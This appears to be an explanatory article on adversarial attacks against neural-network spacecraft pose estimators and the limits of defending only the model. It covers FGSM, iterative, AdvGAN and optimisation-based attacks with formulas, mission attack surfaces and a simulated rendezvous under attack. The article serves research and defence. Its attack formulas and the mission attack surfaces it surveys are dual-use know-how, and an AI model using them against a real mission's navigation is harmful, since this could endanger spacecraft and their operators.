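# Adversarial attacks and defences in spacecraft pose estimation, and the limits of protecting only the model

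## How does one spacecraft work out another's position and orientation from images?

Spacecraft pose estimation means determining, from on board one spacecraft, the position and orientation of another. A spacecraft needs this information throughout its approach to one it will inspect, refuel, repair or remove. In recent years, engineers have increasingly used neural networks to estimate pose from camera images. These networks are known to be vulnerable to attackers, who can calculate a small change to the image that makes the output badly wrong. Researchers studying adversarial attacks and defences in this field examine how far such a change can move the estimate, which measures in the network limit the damage, and which other parts of a mission an attacker could use instead.

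The approaching spacecraft is called the chaser, and the one it approaches is the target. Some targets make the chaser's task easier by carrying markers around a docking port or sending their own position over a radio link. A non-cooperative target, usually a dead satellite or a piece of debris, sends no information about its position or orientation. The chaser then has only its own sensors and computers, as Park and D'Amico (2024) point out in *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision*. Most work in the field still assumes that the chaser's operator has an accurate 3D model of the target.

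Several sensors could measure another spacecraft's position and orientation. Lidar measures distance with laser light, but it is heavy and needs power. According to *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Church and Nikolian, 2026), the lidar that the life-extension craft MEV-1 used for docking weighs 12.4 to 15.3 kg and draws roughly 71 W. A stereo pair of cameras is lighter and gets distance from the difference between two views, but beyond close range it needs a wide separation between the cameras, synchronised exposures and careful calibration. A single camera is small and cheap enough for even a very small satellite to carry, perhaps with a spare.

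One image contains no direct measurement of distance, so the software has to infer it from the target's apparent size and shape, which takes computing power. Church and Nikolian ran a network of 840 million parameters on a small computer module, an NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX. One pass took 133.8 milliseconds with the board drawing 32.0 W, or 419.8 milliseconds at 10.8 W. With a network that large, using a camera instead of lidar still saves power, but less than a comparison of the sensors alone would suggest.

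The pose consists of six numbers. Three give the target's position relative to the camera, as two sideways distances and the range along the camera's line of sight. The other three give its orientation, such as three angles. Software often stores the orientation as a quaternion, four numbers whose squares add up to one, so only three can vary freely.

### Two designs for the estimator

Earlier systems used hand-written rules to find edges and corners in an image, then matched these to a 3D model. Pauly, Rharbaoui and colleagues (2023), in *A survey on deep learning-based monocular spacecraft pose estimation*, report that these methods do poorly in the lighting found in orbit, where no air softens the shadows and contrast is extreme. A neural network learns from examples instead. According to Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer (2025), in *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven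 Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, engineers usually render a large set of images from a computer model of the target, use them to train the network on the ground, and upload its weights (the numbers it has learned) to the chaser.

In direct regression the network outputs the pose straight from the image. A recent example is the system that Ancey, Price and colleagues (2025), in *FastPose-ViT*, built. It works as follows:

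1. A detector draws a box around the target, and the software crops the image to that box and resizes it. Without this step a distant target would lose most of its detail, because the camera image is 1,920 by 1,200 pixels and the smaller version of the network takes only 224 by 224.
2. A vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, turns the crop into nine numbers. Three describe position relative to the crop. Six describe two columns of a rotation matrix.
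3. Fixed formulas fill in the third column, undo the effect of the crop, and correct for perspective, since an object away from the centre of the picture looks rotated even when it is not.

The whole process takes about 75 milliseconds per image on a small onboard-class computer. Its accuracy depends on the detector. Ancey and colleagues show a case in which a badly placed bounding box led to a wrong pose.

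A keypoint method splits the work between a network and a geometric solver. It also starts by cropping the image, and the network then finds points whose 3D positions on the target engineers already know. Legrand and colleagues list eleven such points for the satellite in the standard test images: the eight corners of the body and the tips of three antennas. In a common version, the network produces a heatmap for each point, showing where it probably lies, and the software takes the peak as the point's location.

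What remains is the Perspective-n-Point problem, or PnP: computing a pose from known 3D points and their 2D image positions. If a rotation R and a position t carry a point on the target to the coordinates (X, Y, Z) in front of the camera, the point should appear in the image at

u = fX/Z + c_x,  v = fY/Z + c_y

where f is the focal length in pixels and (c_x, c_y) is the centre of the image. The solver looks for the R and t that bring all the predicted positions as close as possible to the ones the network found. Many systems also throw out points that do not fit the rest. The network therefore influences the pose only through the image positions of a few points, and those points have to agree with the shape of a rigid body. Direct regression has no comparable check built in.

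Researchers score both designs in the same way. The position error is the straight-line distance between the estimated and the true position:

E_T = ‖t_est − t_true‖

Some results divide this by the range, so that 0.01 means one per cent of the distance. The attitude error is the single angle through which one would have to turn the estimated orientation to reach the true one:

E_R = 2 arccos |⟨q_est, q_true⟩|

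Here q is the quaternion and the brackets stand for the dot product. The formula takes the absolute value because q and −q describe the same orientation.

### SPEED, SPEED+ and the synthetic-to-real gap

Close approaches in orbit are rare, and few photographs from them have an exactly known pose, so most published results rest on two datasets from Stanford's Space Rendezvous Laboratory. *Pose Estimation for Non-Cooperative Spacecraft Rendezvous Using Neural Networks* (Sharma and D'Amico, 2019) introduced the first, the Spacecraft Pose Estimation Dataset (SPEED), which shows Tango, a satellite from the PRISMA formation-flying mission. SPEED has 15,000 synthetic images at ranges of 3 to 50 metres, half of them with real pictures of the Earth behind the satellite. It also has 300 real photographs of a full-scale mock-up, taken using a robotic arm and special lamps. The training set contains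 12,000 of the synthetic images and none of the real ones.

Keeping the real photographs out of training revealed how much accuracy a model trained on rendered images can lose on real ones. Sharma and D'Amico's own network had a mean attitude error of 8.4° on synthetic test images and 18.2° on the photographs. This loss of accuracy is called the synthetic-to-real gap.

SPEED+, a larger test of the same problem, contains 59,960 synthetic images of Tango and 9,531 real images of a mock-up. The real images are split into a lightbox set, which imitates diffuse sunlight reflected from the Earth, and a sunlamp set, which imitates direct sunlight, with black shadows and glare. Ancey and colleagues' direct-regression design had a mean attitude error of 0.42° on SPEED, where the test images are mainly synthetic. When they retrained it for SPEED+ and tested it on the real images, the error was 12.3°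 on lightbox and 18.3° on sunlamp. Part of the remedy is augmentation, which randomly varies properties such as brightness, blur and noise in the training images. In one of their comparisons, augmentation reduced the average error over the two real sets from 59.7° to 20.9°.

Keypoint methods have done much better on these photographs. Church and Nikolian reported the lowest mean errors so far in September 2026, 1.17° on lightbox and 1.56° on sunlamp, with a network trained only on synthetic images. They used the true pose to crop each image, so these figures exclude any error a detector would have added. The means can also hide rare, large failures. The error exceeded 30° in about 0.1% of lightbox frames and 0.2% of sunlamp frames, often because Tango is nearly symmetric and the network estimated a mirror image of the correct pose. In smaller versions of the network, the same nearly black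 or glare-flooded frames caused failures in more than one training run, which suggests that failures would come in clusters during an approach.

A second gap separates laboratory images from those taken in orbit. Park and D'Amico note that the mock-up's materials and surfaces differ from those of the real satellite. A good score on SPEED+ is therefore evidence of how well a network handles laboratory images, and a reasonable but unproven guide to how it will perform in flight. The gap affects how far the network's estimates can be trusted as well as how accurate they are, because a network can be wrong on unfamiliar images without any outward sign.

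### From the estimate to the thrusters

A chaser normally steers using a series of images rather than a single one. The pose estimated from each image goes to a navigation filter, usually some form of Kalman filter, which tracks the target's relative position, velocity and orientation. At each step, the filter uses the equations of motion to predict the next measurement, compares the prediction with the measurement that arrives, and corrects its own estimate based on the uncertainty of both. Guidance software plans a path from the corrected estimate, and control software turns the path into thruster firings, which move the chaser and so change the next image.

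*Addressing Domain Gap in Vision-Based RPO Technologies for Inspection and Life Extension* (Khan, 2026) describes a current system of this kind at the company Infinite Orbits. A keypoint network supplies measurements and figures for their quality. The filter adjusts the weight it gives the measurements, and the fault-detection software can withhold poor ones. Other arrangements are possible, such as passing the network's heatmaps directly to the filter without a separate pose solution.

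Filtering reduces the effect of errors that vary at random from frame to frame. It is much less effective against an error that keeps the same sign, because standard filters are designed for measurement errors that average to zero.

How much does a small mistake in the image matter in metres? The geometry gives a first answer. A target of size L at range Z spans

w = fL/Z

pixels, so the range is Z = fL/w. If the software misjudges the apparent size by d pixels, the range shifts by about

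ΔZ ≈ Z²d/(fL)

With a focal length of 3,000 pixels, close to that of the SPEED camera, a target one metre across spans 300 pixels at 10 metres, and a 3-pixel error in that span puts the range off by 0.1 metres. At 30 metres the target spans 100 pixels, and the same error puts the range off by 0.9 metres, nine times as much at three times the distance.

Sideways position is far less sensitive to image errors than distance is. Moving the target's image by 3 pixels without changing its size shifts the estimate by Zd/f, which is 1 centimetre at 10 metres and 3 centimetres at 30. Sharma and D'Amico found the same pattern on synthetic images, where their mean error was 0.78 metres along the line of sight and about 0.05 metres in each sideways direction.

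The example is simplified. A PnP solver uses many points, and errors in random directions partly cancel. The errors do not cancel if every point shifts outward from the target's centre, because the target then looks larger and therefore closer. Random errors seldom produce this pattern, but an attacker could try to create it.

### Attacks, and the parts of a mission

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, calculated to make a model's output wrong. In its simplest form the attacker adds a pattern δ to an image x, subject to a limit ε on how much any pixel may change:

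x′ = x + δ,  |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The scale runs from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness, so ε = 0.01 allows each pixel to change by up to about 2.5 grey levels in an 8-bit image. Random noise of that size is usually harmless, but the attacker chooses the sign and size of each pixel's change to push the output in one direction.

Training a pose network involves calculating how its error would change with each of its weights, then adjusting the weights to reduce the error. The same method can calculate how the error would change with each pixel of an image. Legrand and colleagues kept a pose network's weights fixed and passed its error back to a second program that draws images, until the program produced images from which the network recovered the right pose. These images consisted mainly of structural edges and asymmetrical features such as antennas, which shows engineers what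 the network relies on. An attacker would use the same calculation to change the pixels so that the error increases.

How easily an attacker can do this depends on what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the model and its weights, so they can compute the derivatives exactly. In a black-box attack, they can only submit inputs and observe outputs, so they must search by trial and error. In a transfer attack, they build or obtain a substitute model, calculate the perturbation on it, and rely on that perturbation working on the real model. Public datasets make it easy to train a substitute for a Tango estimator. For an operational mission, the attacker would first need a good 3D model of the target and some idea of how the operator trained the network.

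The attacker also needs a way in, and a mission offers more places for that than the camera. Its main parts are these:

- The spacecraft, with its sensors, computers, flight software and thrusters.
- The radio links that carry commands and software up, and images and status data down.
- The ground segment: the stations, networks and control centres on Earth that command the spacecraft and receive its data.
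- The supply chain, meaning the outside sources of the mission's hardware, software, data and trained models.

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could enter or influence it. A pose network is involved in every part of that surface. Its weights start on the ground and reach the chaser by radio. Church and Nikolian adapted theirs from DINOv3, a general vision model from Meta. Sharma and D'Amico received their 3D model of Tango from OHB Sweden, the German Aerospace Center and the Technical University of Denmark. A finished estimator therefore contains a good deal that its operator did not make, though this does not imply that anyone has tampered with these sources.

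### Which missions use learned pose estimation?

Published plans for flights are easier to find than reports of completed ones. The clearest plan is Tom & Jerry, a pair of satellites that Infinite Orbits (2026) plans to launch in mid-2027 to demonstrate close inspection in low Earth orbit. Khan presents the company's keypoint network as part of the preparation for an in-orbit demonstration of that name. In *Adaptive Vision-Based Relative Navigation for Autonomous Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*, Peluso and Lebegue describe related software from the company's Luxembourg branch, which combines a detector, a keypoint network, a pose solver and a filter. They list Tom & Jerry as a next step, followed by Endurance, a mission to extend the life of satellites in geostationary orbit. The software was still in ground validation, and the team had not yet dealt with the synthetic-to-real gap when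 it ran tests in September 2025. The target in Tom & Jerry is the company's own satellite, so the demonstration will be easier than approaching a derelict one.

Other groups are still developing their systems. *Validation Methodologies for AI-Based Vision Systems for Autonomous Navigation in Space* (Rebsamen, Höfflin and Wassner, 2026) describes work on a camera that estimates pose on its own space-qualified chip. *Development and Test of Deep Learning Techniques for Stereo-based Pose Estimation* (Heydrich, Bonham-Carter and colleagues, 2025) applies deep learning to stereo images for small satellites. The computers are somewhat further along than the software. Church and Nikolian note that modules from the Jetson Orin NX family flew on two payloads in 2026.

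The European Space Agency (ESA) has been cautious about machine learning for image processing. In the talk *Current and future developments of on-board autonomy in GNC systems at ESA*, Casasco (2026) sees high potential in it, but wants it combined with existing methods and calls verification a hard problem. An ESA project on pose networks, which ended in 2025, achieved an angular accuracy better than 1.5° and valid solutions in over 99% of standard scenarios. Casasco still recommended an experiment in orbit to speed up adoption, which suggests that ESA did not regard the technique as proven in flight. Casasco also lists ClearSpace-1, RISE and ELSA-M among the missions adopting vision-based navigation, but that term includes hand-written image processing, so the list does not show that any of the three will fly a learned estimator.

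Missions that have flown have used other methods. MEV-1 used lidar. Otter Pup, a docking demonstrator from the US company Starfish Space, carried two stereo cameras for depth and a third for alignment, according to a filing with the FCC, the US communications regulator. Starfish's later Remora mission came closer to the single-camera approach. Its software estimated relative position from one visible-light camera, computed a trajectory and commanded the thrusters in a continuous loop, down to about 1,250 metres from the target, according to NASASpaceflight's *Starfish Space announce Autonomous Rendezvous and Proximity mission success with Impulse Space* (2025).

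Remora is good evidence that a camera can guide an approach with no operator involved, but it is weak evidence about pose estimation. Through a camera like SPEED's, a one-metre object at 1,250 metres spans between two and three pixels, too few to show its orientation. Some operator may already have flown a learned pose estimator at close range, since companies and armed forces need not disclose their flight software. The public record from 2025 and 2026 mostly shows the technique being prepared for flight, so most of the evidence about how it behaves under attack has to come from experiments on the ground.

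## How far can a small change to an image move the pose estimate?

*Resilient Machine Learning in Space Systems* (Khadka, Sthapit and colleagues, 2022) reports the most detailed published test of attacks on single images of a spacecraft. The strongest attack moved the estimate of one position coordinate by more than 0.4, probably metres, in about nine out of ten images. The attacker had full knowledge of the network, which was weak even for its time. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the much better networks of 2025 and 2026, so the evidence on those has to come from attacks on related systems.

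### Why tiny changes add up

A linear model shows the effect most clearly. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for pose networks, has 50,176 of them. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.001, some positive and some negative, and an attacker may change each pixel by 0.01. An attacker who knows the signs brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the others. Every change then pushes the output the same way, and the total is

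50,176 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.50

If the output is a position in metres, it has moved by half a metre, although no pixel has changed by as much as three grey levels out of 255. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel. Their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of pixels, which here is 224:

224 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.002

That is two millimetres. The attacker's whole advantage, a factor of 224, comes from knowing which way to change each pixel.

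This is why a network can tolerate noisy images and still be easy to attack. *Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* (Kisantal, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the synthetic images in SPEED contain random noise with a variance of 0.0022, which typically changes each pixel by about 0.047, or 12 grey levels, at full resolution. In the linear example, noise that strong would move the output by about one centimetre. The attacker moves it fifty times as far by changing each pixel about a fifth as much.

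Neural networks are not linear, but over a small enough change they behave almost as if they were:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σ g_i δ_i

Here f(x) is the output for image x, δ_i is the change to pixel i, and g_i is the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. The derivatives act as the weights. They differ from one image to the next, so a pattern that works well on one image may do little on another. The approximation also gets worse as the changes grow, which is why the stronger attacks take several steps.

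The example assumes that the attacker changes exactly the pixels that enter the network. Shrinking the camera image beforehand blends neighbouring pixels, which would weaken a fine pattern, but an attacker who knows how the software resizes the image can include that step in the calculation.

### From the gradient to an attack

The Fast Gradient Sign Method, FGSM, turns the linear argument into a formula. Let L be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and ∇L the list of its derivatives with respect to every pixel. The attack is

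x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

The attacker raises or lowers each pixel by ε, whichever increases the loss. If the network is nearly linear over that range, no other change of at most ε per pixel increases the loss more. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as a training step on a single image.

Iterative FGSM takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025), which concerns software that tracks a moving camera while mapping its surroundings, gives the step as

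δ ← δ + α·sign(∇L)

where α is the step size. After each step the attacker trims δ so that no pixel has changed by more than ε in total.

Researchers developed these attacks mainly for classifiers, networks that assign an image to a category, and there success is easy to define: the label changes. A pose estimate has no label. Almost any change to the image shifts it a little, so the attacker has to decide in advance how large a shift counts. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, worked out such a version for networks that steer cars. In place of another label, the attacker seeks the output f(x) + Δ, where Δ is a chosen offset. The attack succeeds if

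|f(x′) − f(x)| > τ

for some threshold τ. *UniAda* (2026), a later attack on driving networks, describes the same kind of threshold as the normal criterion for regression.

A success rate for a regression attack therefore means little without its threshold. The formula also compares the attacked output with the network's original output, not with the true pose. If the original estimate was half a metre too far left, an attack that moves it to the right can count as a success even though it improves the estimate. This can matter when the network is inaccurate, but hardly matters otherwise.

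The rewriting is easiest to see in the optimisation-based attack. For a classifier, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label c′:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = c′

with every pixel kept between 0 and 1. For regression, Deng and colleagues replace the label with the shifted output and turn the condition into a second cost:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ + J(f(x + δ), f(x) + Δ)

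J measures how far the output is from the one the attacker wants. A standard optimiser adjusts the pixels over many steps, up to 100 in Deng and colleagues' tests. This attack has no fixed ε. It makes large changes to a few pixels if they reduce J enough to outweigh the penalty for larger changes, whereas FGSM changes nearly all pixels by the same amount.

AdvGAN moves most of the work to an earlier stage. The attacker trains a second network, the generator G, to turn an ordinary image into an adversarial one, using the loss

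L_AdvGAN = J(f(G(x)), f(x) + Δ) + α·L_GAN

The first term rewards the generator for moving the estimate by Δ. The second comes from another network, trained to distinguish altered images from originals, and pushes the generator to keep its changes inconspicuous. α, which is unrelated to the step size above, sets the balance between the two terms. Once trained, the generator needs no more gradients. In Deng and colleagues' measurements on a desktop graphics card, it added about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 42 to 62 for iterative FGSM and 105 to 244 for the optimisation-based attack. On such hardware, any of these attacks would be fast enough for a camera that delivers several images a second, but a spacecraft's computer is usually much slower.

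### The 2022 test on SPEED

Khadka and colleagues applied iterative FGSM, AdvGAN and the optimisation-based attack to a satellite pose estimator and presented the results at the IEEE Aerospace Conference in March 2022. The estimator was a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, which took a SPEED image and output the pose directly. The attacks were white-box and targeted only the x position, one of the two sideways coordinates in SPEED. An attack counted as successful if it shifted x by more than the threshold.

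The table sets the results beside those for three driving networks, whose steering angles run from −1 to 1.

| Attack | Khadka and colleagues, x shifted by more than 0.1 | Same test, more than 0.4 | Deng and colleagues, steering shifted by more than 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 91.46% | 45.13% | 16.2% to 59.2% |
| AdvGAN | 90% | 42.39% | 98.0% to 100% |
| Optimisation-based | 100% | 90.5% | 91.2% to 99.3% |

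At the lower threshold, all three attacks nearly always worked on the pose network. At the higher threshold, two of them failed on more than half the images, but the optimisation-based attack still worked on nine in ten. Testing only iterative FGSM at 0.4 would have made the network seem about twice as robust as it was.

AdvGAN did about as well as iterative FGSM on the pose network and far better on the driving networks. This may be partly because Deng and colleagues gave iterative FGSM an ε of 0.01 and five steps, but let AdvGAN change a pixel by up to 0.3, an obvious change to the picture. These limits are too far apart for the percentages to rank the methods fairly. The highest success rate against each network is the most useful figure, because a real attacker would choose the method that works.

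#### What does a threshold of 0.1 mean?

Khadka and colleagues give no unit for their thresholds, but it is most likely metres. SPEED records positions in metres, and Kisantal and colleagues report that the starter code for the competition built on SPEED, which also used a ResNet with seven outputs, left those outputs unscaled. If the attacked network did the same, the thresholds are 10 and 40 centimetres. If Khadka and colleagues rescaled the position before training, as is common, the same numbers would stand for some other distance. The driving thresholds are rescaled values of this kind, and Deng and colleagues chose 0.3 partly because a car with that much steering error clearly heads the wrong way.

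If the shifts are in metres, they are large compared with any visible change in the image. With a focal length of 3,000 pixels, a target 10 metres away would have to move 30 pixels across the full-size image to account for a 10-centimetre shift, and 120 pixels to account for 40 centimetres. A target 30 metres away would have to move 10 and 40 pixels. The perturbation does not move the target in the image. If the estimated position were drawn on the attacked image, a person could probably see that it did not match a target 10 metres away.

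The shifts would also be large compared with the ordinary errors of a good estimator. The winner of the SPEED competition had a mean position error of 3.2 centimetres on synthetic images, counting all three coordinates, but the attacked network was far less accurate than that.

#### A weak network

Khadka and colleagues built on a student project at the University of California, San Diego, which Hussain, Bhanu and colleagues describe in *Satellite Pose Estimation using Convolutional Neural Networks*. The students took a ResNet-50 trained to classify everyday photographs and replaced its last layer with one that outputs three position coordinates and a quaternion. Their best version scored 1.291 on the synthetic test images, while the winning team scored 0.0094. The score adds the attitude error in radians to the position error as a fraction of the distance, so lower is better. If all of the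 1.291 came from attitude, the average attitude error would be 74°.

A network this poor may have had ordinary position errors larger than the lower threshold of 10 centimetres. The teams that finished ninth and tenth in the competition scored better than the students, yet had mean position errors of 0.73 and 2.66 metres. Much of such an error normally lies along the line of sight, so the error in x would be smaller, but it could still exceed 10 centimetres. If it did, a 10-centimetre shift caused by the attack would matter little to a chaser whose estimates were already unusable, so the 40-centimetre results are more informative.

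The competition also gives reason for caution about the design of the network that Khadka and colleagues attacked. Among the ten best entries, those that used a keypoint network and a PnP solver had a mean attitude error of 1.31°, compared with 9.76° for those that regressed the pose directly. The attacked network therefore differs from both the best estimators of 2019 and recent keypoint networks such as Church and Nikolian's.

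#### Full knowledge, one coordinate

White-box access gives an attacker the best conditions. When Deng and colleagues tested perturbations calculated on one driving network against the other two, the success rate fell to about 4% on average. The most successful combination reached 30%, using a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. They suggest keeping a network's details secret.

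Results from object pose estimation make that advice look less safe. *Adversarial samples for deep monocular 6D object pose estimation* (2022) describes an attack that fooled all three mainstream classes of network for estimating the pose of everyday objects, and that transferred well between networks. That task is much closer to spacecraft pose estimation than steering is. Deng and colleagues also tested transfer only between networks with different architectures, whereas an operator who adapts a public model, as Church and Nikolian did, makes the architecture easier to guess. On present evidence, secrecy probably makes an attack harder, but nobody has measured by how much for spacecraft.

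Khadka and colleagues tested attacks on x, but not on attitude or the distance to the target, which is the most important coordinate in many approaches. A perturbation that changes x need not change the other outputs consistently. Changing several outputs at once is harder because the best pixel changes for each may conflict, but *UniAda* does so with a universal perturbation against driving networks that predict steering and acceleration together. For spacecraft, the success rates for x do not show how often an attacker would succeed against range or the whole pose.

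The images were also synthetic. The gap between synthetic and real images makes an estimator less accurate, but not necessarily easier to push in a chosen direction. The figures do not show whether the attacks would have worked better or worse on real images. Khadka and colleagues also tested some defences and concluded that the network remained vulnerable.

### Do newer estimators resist better?

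Little has been published about attacks on newer spacecraft networks. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2023) adapts FGSM to another convolutional network, the same broad type as ResNet, and is mainly about detecting attacks during a rendezvous. *A Filtering Algorithm for Spacecraft Detection to Resist Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers spacecraft detection, the step before pose estimation, and attacks that use patches, which are conspicuous patterns confined to one area of an image. As of December 2026, no attack study published in the past two years appears to measure how far a perturbation can move a transformer-based or keypoint-based estimate of a spacecraft's pose.

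A transformer's design does not rule out the attacks above. For example, an attacker with the weights of Ancey and colleagues' network could calculate derivatives through the network and the fixed formulas that follow it. The size of the resulting errors is an open question that only an experiment can answer.

Keypoint methods are harder to attack because a geometric solver comes between the network and the pose, but a PnP solver does not stop a white-box attacker. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested an aircraft landing system in which a network finds the four corners of a runway and a PnP solver calculates the aircraft's position from them. Ordinary PnP software does not supply derivatives, so during the attack they replaced it with a version that does. This let the attack follow the gradient from the final position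 error back to the image. On 1,000 images, the two solvers had similar median errors, 5.9% and 6.8% of the distance.

Theau and Ducoffe rotated the images, as if the aircraft had rolled, and adjusted their contrast instead of adding an adversarial perturbation. On 100 images they compared a gradient attack with random trials and with GeoRobust, a search method that divides the range of possible angles and contrasts into boxes and keeps subdividing those that might contain the worst case. The gradient attack did no better than random trials when only the angle could vary, and worse when contrast could vary too. With up to 10° of rotation and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal, the median error it caused levelled off at around 500 metres. GeoRobust passed 1,000 metres, the limit they had set for a safe estimate, within two seconds per image. They counted an image in which the network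 found too few corners as an error of 5,000 metres, so these figures mix wrong positions with missing ones.

Gradients may still be useful against keypoint methods. Rotation and contrast give the attacker only two quantities to adjust, so a few random trials cover most of the possibilities. A pixel perturbation has tens of thousands of quantities, and the gradient supplies the right sign for each. The linear example depends on having that many small changes to add up. Theau and Ducoffe did not test pixel changes, so their results are little evidence of how well FGSM would do.

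To mislead the solver, the false points have to fit the target's rigid shape, or the software may discard them. For a sideways shift, the attacker has to move all of them in the same direction by about the same distance. This is harder than changing a single output of a direct-regression network, and it may well make keypoint methods harder to attack. The results on everyday objects suggest that these methods can still be attacked, but those results come from different networks and images.

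Some attacks on pose estimation leave the object unchanged. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (2025) uses backgrounds with repeating, radially symmetric patterns to disrupt networks that estimate where a camera is from several views of a scene. The attack worked in white-box and black-box tests, with both digital and physical images. In orbit the background is the Earth or black sky, which an attacker cannot physically change, but someone able to alter the digital image could change the background as easily as any other part.

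Better accuracy alone is weak evidence that a network resists attack. Deng and colleagues tested three driving networks, of which the most accurate was also the largest, with 68 million parameters. Iterative FGSM succeeded 16.2% of the time on the most accurate network, 59.2% on the second most accurate and 31.8% on the least accurate. The optimisation-based attack succeeded almost equally often on all three, and on 95.8% of images for the largest. A modern spacecraft estimator might also resist a quick attack but fail against a slower one.

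## Would a wrong estimate make a rendezvous fail?

A wrong estimate can make a rendezvous fail. In 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft hit the satellite it was approaching because its navigation data were wrong, though no attacker was involved. The evidence that altered images could cause such a failure is weaker. In one published simulation, long attacks often made the approaching spacecraft miss its goal, but it steered directly by the neural network's output, without the checks a flight system would normally apply.

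### A simulated approach under attack

The simulation appears in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, which Wang, Aouf, Pizarro and Honvault posted as a preprint in 2023 and published in *Advances in Space Research* in 2025. Their estimator uses direct regression. A modified Darknet-19, a convolutional network for recognising objects, reduces a 744 × 480 pixel colour image to 1,000 numbers. Two final layers turn these into three position coordinates and six numbers for the attitude.

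Wang and colleagues rendered 32,500 images of Jason-1, a retired ocean-monitoring satellite, from 13 simulated approaches between 60 and 10 metres. They trained the network on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest, where the average errors were 0.49 metres and 0.68°. These averages may understate the error on a new approach. Each approach covers 50 metres in 2,500 images, so consecutive images are about 2 centimetres apart. If they split the images randomly, which they do not specify, nearly every test image had a close neighbour in the training set.

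In the closed-loop test, the chaser starts 60 metres from the target and has to come within 1 metre of a point 10 metres from the target. At each step the program renders the camera's view, adds an FGSM perturbation if an attack is under way, and passes the image to the network. The guidance rule then moves the chaser up to 1 metre towards the goal, so an undisturbed approach takes about 50 steps.

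Wang and colleagues varied the distance at which the attack began (from 60 to 10 metres, in steps of 10), the number of consecutive frames it lasted, and ε. They report one outcome for each of the 120 combinations. The table lists the starting distances at which an attack made the chaser miss.

| ε | 5 frames | 10 frames | 15 frames | 20 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 m | 20 m or less | 40 m or less | all six distances |
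| 0.3 | none | 20 m or less | 50 m or less | all six distances |
| 0.1 | none | none | none | 40 m and 10 m only |
| 0.05 | none | 20 m or less | 30 m or less | 50 m or less |
| 0.01 | none | none | none | none |

The chaser missed in 38 of the 120 cases, and long attacks near the end did the most harm. Of the 30 attacks that lasted 15 or 20 frames and began within 30 metres, 19 caused a miss, compared with one of the 30 that lasted five frames.

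The likely reason is that the guidance rule needs time to correct the chaser's path after an attack stops and the estimates become accurate again. A 15-frame attack that begins at 20 metres can last beyond the chaser's expected arrival. But this does not explain every miss, because a 20-frame attack from 60 metres should leave about 30 steps for correction, and the chaser still missed at the two highest values of ε. The attack may have pushed it outside the region covered by the training images, where the network could be unreliable even on clean images. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues do not report the paths.

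#### How small were the changes?

An ε of 0.5 or 0.3 changes pixels by half or nearly a third of the full brightness range, which anyone looking at the images would notice. The results at 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, are more worrying because 10 of 24 attacks succeeded.

None of the 24 attacks at 0.01 made the rendezvous fail. These cases are the closest the experiment has to a control, since they show that the estimator could complete the approach when little disturbed it. They do not show that changes of 0.01 are harmless, because Wang and colleagues did not try the iterative or optimisation-based attacks that Khadka and colleagues used on single images.

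Attacks at ε = 0.1 caused two misses and attacks at 0.05 caused ten, although the average error on single images grew with ε. The 2023 preprint has the same anomaly. It also leaves some result cells blank, and the published version records all of them as failed attacks. Each combination has only one reported outcome, so chance could explain part of the anomaly. The direction of the error probably matters too, because FGSM makes the estimate worse without pushing it in a chosen direction.

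The guidance rule itself may have influenced the results. For the distance p, the published formula amounts to

p_new = p_est − 1 if p_est − p_goal ≥ 1, otherwise p_new = p_goal

The formula calculates the chaser's new position from its estimated position, where one would expect the true one. If the program followed this formula exactly, a 5-metre error in the estimate moved the chaser 5 metres in a single step, and any estimate below 11 metres put it exactly on the goal, wherever it had been. Overestimating the distance would then delay the chaser, and underestimating it would help it arrive. In a real approach, overestimating is the more dangerous error, because the chaser may keep closing when it should stop.

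A miss in this experiment means only that the chaser failed to reach the 10-metre point. The program did not simulate contact with the target, and a real chaser at that distance might be able to back away and try again. I therefore read the results as evidence that a long attack can disrupt an unprotected approach, and I treat the percentages as specific to this simulation.

### What a flight system would add

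The simulated chaser had no navigation filter to compare each estimate with earlier ones, no second sensor, and no rule for abandoning the approach when the estimates became implausible. Adding these would generally make an attack harder. The simulation also left out momentum and orbital motion, which may have helped the chaser. A real spacecraft cannot stop instantly, so accurate estimates could return too late for it to brake.

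Wang and colleagues also tested their estimator on photographs of a one-ninth scale model of Jason-1, after retraining it on rendered images of that model. FGSM caused large position errors on these photographs, while the attitude error typically stayed below 1°. The attack therefore works on real images as well as rendered ones. However, the scale model did not rotate, and no chaser used the estimates to steer.

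Whether a wrong estimate makes a rendezvous fail also depends on the controller. *Tightly-Coupled Estimation and Guidance for Robust Low-Thrust Rendezvous via Adaptive Homotopy* (2026) compares three ways of linking estimation to guidance in a simulated approach to a large piece of debris, with poor measurements but no attacker. Both controllers with fixed settings missed their final objective.

### How a filter rejects a bad measurement

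The difference between a measurement and the navigation filter's prediction of it is the innovation. Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook, give the standard test:

r = y − h(x),  W = HPHᵀ + R,  m² = rᵀW⁻¹r

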